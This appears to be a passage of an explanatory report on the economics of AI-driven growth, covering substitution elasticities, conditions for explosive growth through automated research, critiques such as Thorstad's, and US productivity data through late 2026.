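The two-task example implies that when σ is below 1, an input that becomes abundant should earn a smaller share of income. Computers fit this well. They have become vastly more abundant, and the share of US business income that goes to owners of computer equipment fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%, according to Jones and Tonetti. The share had risen from 3.7% during the internet boom of the late 1990s, when firms apparently found new uses for computers faster than prices fell. The data come from a 2024 release, so they miss most of the spending on AI data centres. If that spending raises the share for long, it would suggest machines are taking over new tasks quickly enough to outweigh falling prices.

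Weak links can also protect individual jobs. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said hospitals should stop training radiologists. There are now more radiologists than there were then, and Jones notes that they earn more. They do much besides reading scans, and the rest of their work becomes more valuable when software speeds up the reading. Jones expects the opposite for drivers, because a self-driving car can do their whole job.

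Software firms offer a closer test, because AI has very quickly raised the output of one task, writing code. Chen and Stratton found that firms' software output rose by less than the amount of code and that changes piled up in review, as would be expected if review were a weak link.

Such a gap isn't enough to determine σ, however. Suppose AI triples the amount of code that programmers write. If coding is half the work behind a software release and σ is 0.3, releases rise by 30%. If σ is 1 and coding is only a quarter of the work, they rise by 32%. A gap between code and releases is therefore good evidence that coding is a limited part of making software, and weaker evidence that no amount of code could make up for the other parts. Data on how programmers divide their time would help distinguish the two explanations.

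### Whether AI changes the parameters

Coey objects that Jones and Tonetti fit their model to decades in which AI barely mattered, and he doubts that the parameters will stay the same. For example, AI may help scientists find and combine earlier work, so that research gets harder more slowly, which means a lower β.

A small change in β would alter the long-run outcome. Φ is inversely proportional to β, so if β were below about 2.85 instead of 3, Φ would exceed 1 and the third case would end in an explosion. Yet this would hardly affect the next few decades. In the January version, Φ was 1.40, but income per person in 2060 was only 19% above its old trend.

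A direct boost to research raises growth sooner. In the January version, Jones and Tonetti added a one-time 25% increase in research productivity to the automation already in the model. Output per person after 20 years was then 22% above trend instead of 4%, or about one extra percentage point of growth a year. This large effect from a modest assumption supports Coey's view that the simulation's slow growth depends on research continuing much as before.

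Coey's doubt also applies to σ, and the formula's result is very sensitive to σ. Jones and Tonetti base their 0.3 on studies of how easily firms replace labour with capital. One review of these studies estimates 0.3, while two recent papers find higher values, one 0.4 to 0.5 and the other 0.5 to 0.7. Jones and Tonetti treat all of these as upper limits, because the measured figures also include the effect of machines taking over tasks, which they model separately. Automating cognitive work would more than triple output if σ were 0.75, but that is higher than all of these estimates.

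AI might also change σ less than it changes other parameters, because σ describes whether production can do without a task, regardless of who does it. Replacing a human architect with an AI, for example, doesn't make bricklaying any less necessary.

The 0.5% growth rate for the case where people always do some tasks has much weaker support. Jones and Tonetti chose it by introspection. Coey suggests that machines may help people with the bottleneck tasks, such as when a nurse uses AI to decide which patient to see first. If such help made people 2% better at their remaining tasks each year, long-run growth would settle at 2% instead of 0.5%. Tasks that can never be automated would then prevent an explosion in growth without causing stagnation.

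He also points out that new ideas in the model improve all tasks together, whereas companies would have strong reasons to direct research at the bottlenecks. In the two-task economy, if effort works equally well on either task, moving some from design to building so that both improve by 5.5% a year would keep growth at 5.5% permanently. But companies have had good reasons to automate driving for decades, and the work has still taken more than 20 years since self-driving cars completed a desert race for the US defence research agency DARPA in 2005.

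### If machines take over sooner

The blog Bayesian Investor accepts much of the model but thinks Jones and Tonetti expect automation far too late. Their data end between 2017 and 2023, before general-purpose AI could have much effect on them. The blog predicts that by about 2030 robots will do general physical work as well as a typical person, and machines will outperform people at every task growth requires. It bases this on AI's rapid progress at longer and longer computer tasks, which it expects to carry over to physical ones.

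People still did 19% of tasks in 2023. At the historical rate of automation, that share would take about 170 years to fall to 1%, and at the computer industry's rate it would take about 70. For the share to reach 1% by 2030, machines would have to take over roughly a third of the remaining tasks every year from 2023, which is 20 times the historical rate.

If full automation did happen, σ would stop mattering for labour, as the blog argues, because no human task would be left to hold back the others. Output would then be proportional to capital, and its growth rate would equal that of the capital stock plus the rate at which machines improve. Jones and Tonetti assume that firms invest a fifth of output, that capital is worth 2.5 years of output, and that 5% of it wears out each year, so capital grows by 3% a year at first. If machines improve by 10% a year, as at the start of the fast simulation,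 output growth begins at 13% and passes 30% after about 11 years. With full automation in 2030, that would be 2041, close to the blog's forecast of at least 30% by 2040. Reaching 30% takes more than 30 years if machines improve by only 4% a year, and less than five if they improve by 10% and firms invest two fifths of output.

The blog's forecast is therefore reasonable if its prediction about robots is right and machines in general improve as fast as computers have. The blog's disagreement with Jones and Tonetti is mostly about when machines will be able to do physical work, which economic data up to 2023 can't settle.

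Other weak links could remain after human labour stops being one. Bayesian Investor expects energy to limit growth after 2030, and Conversable Economist points out that AI can't create land. By the same formula, if an input that earns 5% of income could not increase at all, infinite amounts of everything else would raise output only 3.6-fold at a σ of 0.3. Energy supply can increase, so a shortage would be more likely to slow explosive growth than to stop it. Land is closer to a fixed limit, though taller buildings and better crops get more out of each acre.

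Bayesian Investor also questions whether the tasks on Jones and Tonetti's list are essential. They expect people to go on comforting patients with dementia and running kindergarten classrooms for decades, but a factory that builds robots needs neither. Such factories could multiply while care remained scarce, so industrial output could explode without GDP doing the same. By Baumol's mechanism, families would spend a growing share of their income on care as robots became cheap, and measured GDP growth would slow towards the pace at which care improved.

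### Production organised around what is cheap

Firms can also avoid a weak link by redesigning the product or the process. Customers could pay by phone, so banks did not need robots to count out cash at a counter. Jones and Tonetti allow for new ways of doing a task but keep the list of tasks fixed. If firms can drop expensive tasks, production depends less on the scarce ones, and σ is higher in the long run than in the short run.

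If reorganisation raised σ from 0.3 to 0.5, infinite productivity in cognitive work would add 50% to output instead of 19%. If firms could also arrange their work so that AI did half of it by value, output would double.

But firms also reorganised around cheap engines, cheap electricity and cheap computing, and US growth stayed close to 2% throughout. Estimates of σ from long periods already include some of the effect of that reorganisation. For AI to raise growth more than these technologies did, firms would have to reorganise more thoroughly or faster than before.

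The effect on annual growth depends heavily on how quickly the gains arrive. Rinehart (2026) told the US Senate Banking Committee that factories did not finish reorganising around electric motors until the 1940s. Moving from a 19% gain to a 50% gain raises output by 26%. Spread over 40 years, that adds about 0.6 percentage points to annual growth, which is easy to mistake for ordinary variation. Over ten years, it adds 2.3 points a year, more than doubling the US growth rate for that decade.

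## How automated research could make growth explode

Automating a fixed set of tasks gives growth a one-time boost. Growth can keep accelerating only if AI helps produce better AI and each improvement speeds up the next.

### Why self-improvement can fizzle out

Suppose AI takes over all research on AI software while the number of chips stays fixed. Some of that research improves efficiency, the amount of useful work a system does per unit of computing power. If efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many automated researchers. Progress then speeds up only if the next doubling takes less than twice as much research.

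In the idea production function with λ = 1, efficiency S grows at the rate c × S^(1−β). If β is ½, each doubling of efficiency raises the growth rate by 41%. If β is 1, the growth rate stays constant. If β is 2, each doubling halves the growth rate, because twice as many researchers face problems four times as hard, so the machines keep improving themselves but at a falling rate.

The explosion that Good thought would "unquestionably" follow is therefore only one possible outcome, as Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues point out in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026).

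### How much automation an explosion needs

Davidson and colleagues identify two feedback loops that can offset diminishing returns. The first is between research fields, where better chips can run more automated researchers, who improve both chips and software, and better software gets more research out of the same chips. The second is in the economy, where better technology raises output and some of the extra output pays for more machines.

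The loops are powerful because some fields are much easier to improve than others. If λ is 1, doubling research effort eventually produces 1/β doublings of technology. This means about five doublings for chips, where β is about 0.2, but only about a third of a doubling for the whole economy, where β is 3.1. For AI software, β is probably near 1.

Davidson and his co-authors derive a condition for explosive growth that covers any number of fields. For software, chips and all other technology, and with a constant human workforce, it comes down to

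f_S/β_S + f_C/β_C + f_T/(β_T × (1 − α)) + f_Y > 1

Each f is the share of work that machines do in software research (S), chip research (C), research on all other technology (T) or production (Y). The sum is the number of further doublings that follow when the amount of automated work doubles. If it is above 1, growth accelerates.

The software and chip terms represent the loop between research fields. If machines do a fifth of chip research, doubling their work eventually doubles chip performance once (0.2/0.2 = 1). The other two terms represent the economic loop. Better technology in other fields raises output, which pays for more chips and more ordinary equipment. The added equipment raises output again, and dividing by 1 − α accounts for that. The last term covers machines that do production work directly.

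With capital's share α at a third, the condition gives these thresholds:

| Where machines do a share f of the work | Sum of the terms | Share needed for an explosion |
|---|---|---|
| All research and production | 7.5 × f | about 13% |
| Software and chip research | 6 × f | 17% |
| Chip research only | 5 × f | 20% |
| Software research only | 1 × f | 100%, and then only borderline |
| Other research only | 0.5 × f | impossible |

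The first three thresholds are low because they use a β of only 0.2 for chips. Trammell and Korinek caution that β is this low only if the chip industry gained nothing from research in other fields. If β for chips were 0.5, the threshold for all research and production would rise to 22%, and the one for chip research alone to 50%.

Crossing a threshold also doesn't make growth fast. Just above 13%, the growth rate would rise so slowly that nobody might notice for decades.

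### Why it hasn't happened already

By Jones and Tonetti's count, machines did 81% of tasks in US business in 2023, far more than 13%, yet growth did not explode. This mismatch arises because the simple condition sets the elasticity of substitution σ to 1. The weight of automated work in production then doesn't fall as the work gets cheaper, so f is also the share of costs that goes to the machines that improve through this loop. Computer equipment earns only about 3% of US business income.

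If σ is below 1, the tasks people still do limit total research effort. Davidson and colleagues find that this limit doesn't prevent an explosion if automation advances fast enough. When people do a share h of research tasks, unlimited machine labour can raise research effort to at most (1/h)^(1/(1−σ)) times what people could do alone. At a σ of 0.3, halving h raises this ceiling 2.7-fold. Research can therefore keep accelerating if h keeps halving, but not if h stops at 5% or even 1%.

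The disagreement with Jones and Tonetti is thus mainly about the speed of automation. At the historical rate they use, the share of tasks done by humans takes about 40 years to halve. A growth explosion this century would require much faster automation, at least in research.

In the simulation by Davidson and his co-authors, output and technology become infinite within six years if machines do all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors. With the values above, the terms add up to about 1.3. Software contributes 1, which is borderline, and most of the rest comes from automating 5% of chip research. The six years start once that much automation is in place, so they don't include the time until AI can do all software research, which is harder to predict.

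### Automating factories or laboratories

According to Trammell and Korinek's survey, automating production is the surer route to fast growth because of reinvestment. When technology improves, output rises, part of the increase becomes new capital, and the new capital raises output again. If capital earns a third of income, total factor productivity (TFP) growth of 1% a year leads to output growth of 1.5%. If machines do all the work and the only input in fixed supply is land, which earns 5% of income, the same TFP growth leads to output growth of 20% a year.

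So an economy with fully automated production could approach the 30% threshold without any acceleration in research. Even if robots improve slowly, rising wages would eventually make them cheaper than people. Trammell and Korinek therefore expect rapid growth at some point, whether or not current data show signs of it.

Automating research alone would less reliably make growth explode. By one calculation, with λ/β at a third and population growth of 1% a year, it would raise long-run technology growth from about 0.33% to 0.5% a year. More output would pay for more automated researchers, but ideas would get harder to find too quickly for growth to keep accelerating.

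The transition could still be dramatic. By one estimate, if AI software were as efficient as a human brain, the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly as many researchers as the world has now. The capacity of Nvidia chips in use has doubled about every ten months. Spending on information processing equipment is less than 2% of US GDP, so it could grow for years before money for chips ran short.

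Aghion and his co-authors showed how research and production can make up for each other. If ξ is the weight of machines in research and α their weight in production, growth is hyperbolic when

ξ / (1 − α) > β

When machines do all research (ξ = 1) and β is 3.1, growth explodes only if machines also do more than 68% of production. The economists Ekerdt and Wu argue that β looks higher than it is because the average researcher became less able as more people entered research. AI companies could avoid that problem by copying their best model. Ekerdt and Wu's estimate implies that β is about 1.7 without this decline in ability, which lowers the share of production needed to 40%, close to capital's share of income today.

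Trammell and Korinek give another reason why AI may face a lower β than people do. A company can combine its computing power into one large system that considers more ideas at once, whereas people have separate brains and communicate slowly. But research might depend on experience from production. If engineers learn how to improve batteries mostly by making them, millions of virtual researchers would soon run out of things to learn from.

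Competition could also weaken the loop. A firm pays for research because it expects to profit until a rival overtakes it, and faster research shortens that period. In one model by Aghion and his co-authors, an invention must pass through two stages and AI speeds up only one of them. Investment in the other stage becomes less profitable, and growth slows. This objection is weaker where governments pay for research, or where a company expects to stay ahead of its rivals by using its own inventions.

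### How hard software is to improve

Whether software research can accelerate on a fixed number of chips depends on whether β is less than 1. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) compares his estimate of the returns to software research with those of Erdil and colleagues, Davidson and Houlden, and Ho and Whitfill. The table shows how many times efficiency doubles for each doubling of research effort, which is 1/β if λ is 1. The last column applies the equation for self-improving software, with efficiency initially growing at a rate that would triple it in a year.

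| Estimate | Field | Doublings of efficiency per doubling of research (range) | Time until efficiency becomes infinite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 (0.53–1.12) | never |
| Tadepalli | Several, pooled | 1.07 (0.45–2.52) | 14 years |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 (0.4–3.6) | 5.5 years |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 (0.73–2.09) | 4.4 years |
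| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 (1.07–3.21) | 1.9 years |

Most central estimates are above 1, but only one range excludes values below 1. The difference between 0.83 and 1.07 matters less in the first few years than "never" and "14 years" suggest. At 0.83, efficiency would still rise about 40-fold in five years and would then be growing by 68% a year. A feedback loop that eventually slows down could therefore transform AI first.

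### Cheaper AI and more capable AI

Most of these estimates treat research effort as a single quantity, which implies that enough copies of a weak researcher can replace a strong one. Tadepalli objects that no number of first-year computer science students could do the work of a leading AI researcher. His model therefore separates efficiency from capability, which it defines as the share of research tasks that AI can do at all.

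With a fixed number of chips, growth can explode only if AI comes to need less computing power per task and also becomes able to do more tasks. If AI becomes more efficient but can't do new tasks, the people doing the remaining tasks limit growth. Without efficiency gains, an AI that can do more tasks has to spread the same computing power across them, so each task gets less.

Tadepalli measures each by its returns, which must be above 1 for an explosion. For efficiency, he divides its yearly growth rate (0.92 in logarithms, or 2.5-fold) by that of staff at AI laboratories (0.86, or 2.4-fold), which gives the 1.07 in the table.

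Nobody has a complete list of AI research tasks, so Tadepalli infers capability from time horizons, which the AI evaluation organisation METR measures. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. Tadepalli uses the lengths of METR's test tasks to estimate that each doubling of the horizon lets AI take over about 60% of the work that only people could do before. He attributes 46% of the growth in horizons to better software and the rest to more computing power. He estimates capability returns at 3.45, well above the threshold.

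Tadepalli then drew 200,000 sets of values from the ranges in published research. Both returns were above 1 in 49% of the draws. He stresses that this isn't the probability of an explosion, since the draws reflect old and noisy data. More usefully, the return on efficiency was the lower of the two in 80% of draws. No draws in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth led to an explosion, compared with 85% in the fastest fifth.

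The capability estimate assumes that the length of a task shows how hard it is to automate. An AI system might complete week-long programming tasks and still be poor at choosing what to study. The model also leaves out the possibility that AI becomes much better than any person at choosing research directions, which could make progress faster than either measure suggests.

### Whether the loop sustains itself yet

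Cunningham and colleagues ask how much a better model must help researchers before progress can accelerate without more people or chips. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Doubling training efficiency raises a model's score by about 4.5 points. They assume that doubling research effort doubles efficiency, since both have roughly tripled each year. For progress to accelerate without more people or chips, a 4.5-point gain must therefore double research effort, which requires about 15% more effort per point.

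Cunningham and his co-authors estimate that the actual productivity gain is 9% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies found no clear gain in programmers' productivity. In a 2026 survey, Anthropic's staff reported that AI made them about four times as productive. Spread evenly over 16 points, a fourfold gain is 9% per point. They think the staff probably overestimated the gain, so the true figure may be lower.

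At 9%, the loop already amplifies outside boosts strongly, though it isn't self-sustaining. Each doubling of efficiency leads to another 0.56 of a doubling, which leads to another 0.32, and so on. An outside boost that would have doubled efficiency once therefore doubles it about 2.3 times.

The 9% is also an average over a period in which AI became more useful to researchers. If the whole fourfold gain had come with the last eight points, the figure for those points would be 17%, above the threshold. Other evidence points to a rising trend. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. At Anthropic, the lines of code each engineer added per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. But lines of code are a poor measure of research, because AI makes it easy to write more than a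 project needs.

Even a self-sustaining loop might produce only a short burst of progress. Suppose training a model takes two equally expensive processes, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that process becomes free, the total cost only halves. Progress then continues only if AI starts improving the other process too.

### Experiments need computing power

AI researchers learn mostly by training models and seeing what happens. Only about 10% of OpenAI's computing power for research and development in 2024 went into final training runs, according to an Epoch AI estimate that Cunningham and his co-authors cite. The rest went into experiments and other work whose results did not directly become a product. Automated researchers could propose thousands of experiments a day but still have to wait for chips to run them.

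How much this matters again depends on σ. Cunningham and colleagues cite another estimate, in which researchers' pay accounted for about a third of the cost of developing AI models. If the other inputs stayed fixed, unlimited free researchers would raise effective research effort by only 19% at a σ of 0.3 and 50% at 0.5, the same percentages by which unlimited cognitive work would raise US output. Whitfill and Wu's estimates of σ for AI research range from almost no substitution to easy substitution.

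More efficient software lets researchers run more experiments on the same chips, because each experiment needs less computing power. But some improvements work only in large models. Hans Gundlach and colleagues examined improvements between 2012 and 2023 that together made training almost 7,000 times as efficient at the largest scale. Tadepalli reports that only about a 2.6-fold gain was independent of scale. If future improvements are similar, progress would stall without larger training runs. However, researchers may have looked for improvements that suit large models because they expected to have more chips every year. With a fixed supply, they might look for other kinds.

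The world's AI computing capacity has been growing about 3.3-fold a year, so a chip shortage is more likely to slow the acceleration of research than to prevent it. Local opposition could slow data centre construction, though. It led to the cancellation of at least 20 US projects in the first three months of 2026.

Tadepalli leaves experiments out of his model, which amounts to assuming there is always enough computing power to test AI's ideas. His 49% share for whether AI labour could sustain an explosion would be lower if experiments were a tight bottleneck.

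### Thorstad's case against the singularity

The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that growth could keep accelerating until machines are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people, as the singularity hypothesis claims. *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2024) argues that such an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence, and that growth would be limited by bottlenecks, physical constraints and the increasing difficulty of finding good ideas.

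Thorstad notes that a billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) led to more than 40 approved drugs in the 1950s, but fewer than one by the 2000s. He argues that machines would face the same decline because the easy discoveries are gone. This objection works against Good, who ignored diminishing returns, but Davidson and his co-authors already include them as β. Their condition shows that growth could explode even though ideas get harder to find, and whether it does depends on the size of β in each field.

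Thorstad's bottlenecks are steps within a program that limit its overall speed. If nothing can speed up a tenth of the program's steps, it can become at most ten times as fast.

He also argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than computing power. In chess, Go, weather prediction and protein folding, exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in performance. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, replies that this result depends on the scale used to measure performance. Chess ratings are logarithmic, so if a player's rating rises by the same amount each year, their odds of beating a fixed opponent grow exponentially. Neither scale is obviously the right one for intelligence. Economists can avoid choosing between them by measuring how much research or output a system produces.

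The philosopher David Chalmers defended the idea of a singularity with the example of Alan Turing. He argued that Turing was only slightly more able than an average person, yet Turing's work led to the computer while the average person's would have led to nothing important. Thorstad replies that a single example from the early days of computing can't show that returns will stay high after many rounds of improvement. The same objection applies to the rapid progress of 2025 and 2026, which came after Thorstad wrote. That progress weakens his case that intelligence is growing slowly, but two fast years don't show that the next ten will be as fast.

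### How short each round can get

Even when returns are strong, each round of AI building better AI takes time, which Ord calls the generation time. Ord shows that capability can reach infinity at a finite date only if the generation time falls towards zero quickly enough. Suppose each generation of AI is 50% more capable than the last and takes half as long to build. If the first takes six months, the next takes three, and infinitely many generations fit into one year. But if no generation can take less than a month, capability ends up growing about 130-fold a year.

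Training runs, chip factories and tests all take a minimum amount of time, so Ord expects growth to speed up and then level off at a very high constant rate, until capability approaches some limit. This is a good argument against a literal infinity, but a weaker one against a singularity in the sense of progress far beyond human pace. These delays also mean that the six years in Davidson and colleagues' simulation may be too short if each round of research takes months, because the simulation uses continuous equations.

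### Signs that AI research is speeding up

In November 2026, METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold a year. They were about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks. Tadepalli used a doubling time of 4.3 months. METR's newer figure raises his estimate of capability returns from 3.45 to about 4.1, but this hardly changes his conclusion because efficiency was the tighter limit.

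These tasks mostly involve software and have answers that METR can check. As Ord notes, even an infinite time horizon would only mean that a model never fails at this kind of task. GDP also includes much work that nobody can check automatically, and physical work that a model on a computer can't do.

OpenAI published a record of its models' pretraining loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026). Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen, in this case OpenAI's own code. METR used these data in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (November 2026) to calculate that loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Standard scaling laws, which relate loss to the size of a training run, would suggest a slowdown.

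This is the most direct evidence that progress in AI itself has accelerated. It is weaker evidence of a self-sustaining loop, because OpenAI may also have used many more chips and researchers. To separate these causes, outsiders would need to know how many of each the company used. A lower loss on code is also a poor measure of how much the model adds to output elsewhere.

The falling cost of AI is evidence about efficiency, the largest uncertainty in Tadepalli's model. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Epoch AI, September 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. Some of that comes from cheaper chips and lower profit margins. For efficiency returns to be above 1, efficiency has to grow faster than research effort, which Tadepalli estimates grows 2.4-fold a year. Efficiency growth would be below that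 threshold only if chips and margins accounted for more than a fivefold fall in cost each year. But the threshold may be higher, because research effort may have grown faster in 2026 than he assumed, since AI now does much more of the work.

Lower AI costs raise GDP by making AI worth using for more tasks. They don't help with tasks AI can't yet do, and once AI is a small part of a task's cost, further price cuts have little effect.

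In mathematics, AI has not only sped up human researchers but also solved problems they had failed to solve for decades. In October 2026, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem about how well computers can approximate solutions. According to Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026), the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz said the proof uses a completely new construction. An AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers, followed in November. That month, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published a faster method for finding the cheapest way to connect a network, and wrote that AI had generated all the main ideas.

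These results counter the objection that AI can only recombine what people already know. They also come from a field with unusually few bottlenecks, since a proof needs no laboratory and a computer can check it. Cunningham and his co-authors expect the fastest progress in such fields, and think AI's progress there could accelerate while its broader abilities improve much more slowly. Better algorithms can feed back into AI research, but most proofs have no immediate effect on GDP.

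TFP would have to grow by about 19% a year for research to raise GDP growth to 30% a year, assuming capital keeps pace. At the economy's β of 3.1, research effort across all fields would need to grow by about 72% a year, doubling every 15 months. AI computing capacity already doubles about every seven months, so the supply of automated researchers could grow fast enough if AI could do research on crops, medicines and building methods as well as on software. So far, AI has sped up research most in fields that need the fewest physical experiments.

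## What productivity data show so far

Faster progress in AI has not yet pushed US productivity growth much above its long-run average. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), output per hour in private business outside farming rose at an annual rate of 4.9% in the third quarter of 2026, or about 1.2% over the three months. The bureau first estimated an annual rate of 3.6%, but raised it on 8 December after new data showed that businesses had produced more.

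| Period | Growth of output per hour, per year |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2026 | 4.9% |
| Four quarters to the third quarter of 2026 | 2.4% |
| Late 2019 to the third quarter of 2026 | 2.3% |
| Late 2007 to late 2019 | 1.5% |
| Since 1947 | 2.2% |

A single quarter is a poor guide to the trend in productivity. Half of the past year's productivity growth came in the third quarter, and growth in the last quarter of 2025 and the first of 2026 averaged only about 1.3%. Mutikani (2026) reports in *US third-quarter worker productivity revised sharply higher* that GDP grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter while employers added just 63,000 jobs a month. If some employers were slow to hire, productivity growth will drop when they catch up.

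The average since late 2019 is more informative because it covers almost seven years. An hour of work now produces about 5% more than it would if productivity had kept growing at the previous business cycle's rate of 1.5% a year, but less than 1% more than if it had grown at the post-war average. US productivity growth has therefore risen from the slow pace of the 2010s to roughly its normal rate, at least for now, which is evidence against stagnation but not evidence of a singularity.

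It also puts Brynjolfsson well ahead in his bet with Gordon. Productivity needs to grow by only about 0.8% a year through 2029 for the decade's average to reach 1.8%.

Manufacturing has not shared in the improvement. Its output per hour has grown by 0.3% a year since late 2019, and fell by 0.1% over the past year. Explosive growth that depended on robots building more robots would require manufacturing productivity to rise far faster.

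### Why labour productivity and TFP disagree

Subtracting the growth of hours from both sides of the growth accounting equation shows how extra equipment can raise labour productivity without raising TFP:

growth of output per hour = α × (growth of capital − growth of hours) + growth of TFP

Suppose the capital stock grows by 3% a year, hours grow by 1% and α is a third. Growth in capital per hour then adds about 0.7 percentage points to productivity growth. If hours stop growing, it adds 1 point, even though firms invest no more than before and technology improves no faster.

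The San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026) reports that the US economy grew by about 2.5% a year over three years in which employment hardly grew. Labour productivity and total factor productivity (TFP) rose together for most of the period just after the pandemic, but since 2022 labour productivity has risen faster than TFP. Workers have more software and computing power, but the efficiency of the whole economy has improved only modestly.

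The bank's TFP index also corrects for utilisation, which is how intensively firms use their staff and machines. A restaurant that fills its empty tables serves more meals per cook without improving its methods. An uncorrected index would count this as higher efficiency.

The bank uses a regime-switching model to judge whether the trend has changed. The model assumes that the economy moves between long periods of high and low average growth, with a lot of noise from quarter to quarter, and calculates the probability of each regime from the data. At the end of 2025, the probability of a high-growth regime was 57% based on labour productivity, but only 21% based on TFP.

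One quarter of strong growth only modestly raises the probability that productivity is in a high-growth regime. Suppose growth averages 3% in the high regime and 1.5% in the low one, and single quarters typically differ from their regime's average by 3 points. If both regimes seemed equally likely beforehand, a quarter of 4.9% growth would raise the probability of the high regime to 61%.

The low probability for TFP doesn't rule out a boom. Labour productivity also began to outpace TFP in mid-1996, early in the internet boom. When the San Francisco Fed ran its model on data that ended in 1997, the probabilities for both measures were rising but neither was conclusive, and labour productivity gave the more optimistic reading, as it does today. Economists in 1997 faced even more uncertainty because they had only unrevised data. But this is a single precedent, and we remember it because a boom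 followed. A temporary rise in investment would produce much the same pattern at this stage.

### How data centres raise measured output

Suppose a company spends $10 billion on a data centre, including $6 billion on imported chips and other equipment. Statisticians count the $10 billion as investment and subtract the $6 billion of imports, so GDP rises by $4 billion if the builders would otherwise have been idle. Average output per hour may rise without anyone becoming better at their job, if much of the work goes to industries that produce a lot per hour, such as software.

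Once the data centre opens, it needs few staff, so if it earns $2.5 billion a year after paying for electricity and other supplies, national output per hour rises again. Growth accounting attributes this gain to capital, so TFP stays the same. GDP also doesn't subtract wear and obsolescence. If the equipment loses $2 billion of its value every year, the country is only $0.5 billion a year better off.

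Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026), in *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, a Federal Reserve Board note, estimate that spending on software, data centres and computer equipment contributed meaningfully to US growth from 2025 through the first quarter of 2026. The net effect varied a lot between quarters because imports offset much of the spending whenever they rose sharply. The national accounts have no separate line for AI, so the estimate depends on which kinds of spending Soto, Thieu and Allen include and how much of it they assume was imported.

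Measurement errors can also hide real gains. In many services, statisticians infer output from revenue. If AI halves the price of routine legal advice and statisticians miss part of the price cut, the statistics will show lawyers producing less even though clients get the same advice.

### Whether AI caused the pickup

Brynjolfsson argued in the Financial Times in February 2026 that an AI take-off had become visible. He calculated that US productivity grew by about 2.7% in 2025, nearly double the 1.4% average of the previous decade. He pointed to a revision that cut 2025 job gains from 584,000 to 181,000 while output kept growing at a healthy pace (Ma, 2026, *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*). But the 403,000 jobs removed are only about a quarter of a percent of US employment, so the revision raised productivity growth by roughly a quarter of a percentage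 point. It also doesn't show why firms needed fewer workers.

Brynjolfsson explains why AI's productivity gains took years to appear with the productivity J-curve, which he developed with Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson. Firms that adopt a major technology first spend heavily on training and reorganisation. Statisticians count most of this spending as a cost, although it creates lasting value, so measured productivity falls before it rises.

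Suppose a firm's 100 employees produce $10 million a year. The firm assigns ten of them to redesign its work around AI, so output drops to $9 million and measured productivity falls by 10%. When the ten return to their old jobs, the new methods make everyone 5% more productive, and output reaches $10.5 million. Measured productivity has risen by almost 17% from its low point, over three times the true improvement. The J-curve therefore implies that official figures understate progress during the investment phase and overstate it during what Brynjolfsson calls the "harvest phase".

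Imas's *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* cites the three economists' estimate that counting such hidden investment in computers and software would put the level of US TFP 15.9% above the official figure. With AI, however, the dip that the J-curve predicts has not appeared. US productivity grew faster than in the 2010s while firms were supposedly still investing, so if the J-curve was holding productivity down, something else must have raised it.

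Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), staff at the Federal Reserve Board, conclude in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* that AI has had a small effect on aggregate productivity so far and that the recent improvement probably reflects causes that predate the spread of generative AI. They still expect AI to have large and lasting effects eventually. Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, also thinks the gains predate AI, according to Roytburg (2026) in *Workers' share of America's income is at a record low*.

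Labour productivity began its recent rise after 2022, following ChatGPT's release in November of that year but before most companies had adopted AI. Daly of the San Francisco Fed is optimistic about AI but says companies report that they haven't seen the productivity gains yet, according to Axios' *Fed officials warn AI's economic costs may arrive faster than benefits*.

Comparing industries is a better test of whether AI has sped up productivity growth than comparing dates. If it has, growth should have accelerated most in information, finance and professional services, where AI can do more of the work. Soto and his co-authors find that productivity does grow faster in these industries than in less exposed ones such as construction, but this was also true before generative AI, and the gap has not clearly widened since.

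Company surveys give a rough idea of how much AI may be contributing. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) find in *AI, Productivity, and Work* that adoption among US firms is widespread but shallow. According to Imas, their survey of nearly 750 executives implies that AI raised revenue per worker in 2025 by about 0.8% in finance and high-skill services and by about 0.4% in manufacturing, construction and low-skill services. If the executives are right, AI would account for between a third and three fifths of the 1.3 points of faster growth left unexplained in Brynjolfsson's figures. The executives expected the effect to roughly double in 2026.

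The Bureau of Economic Analysis's *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts* uses industry data and links AI to higher productivity in its main model, but the result is less robust when the model uses different dates for AI's spread.

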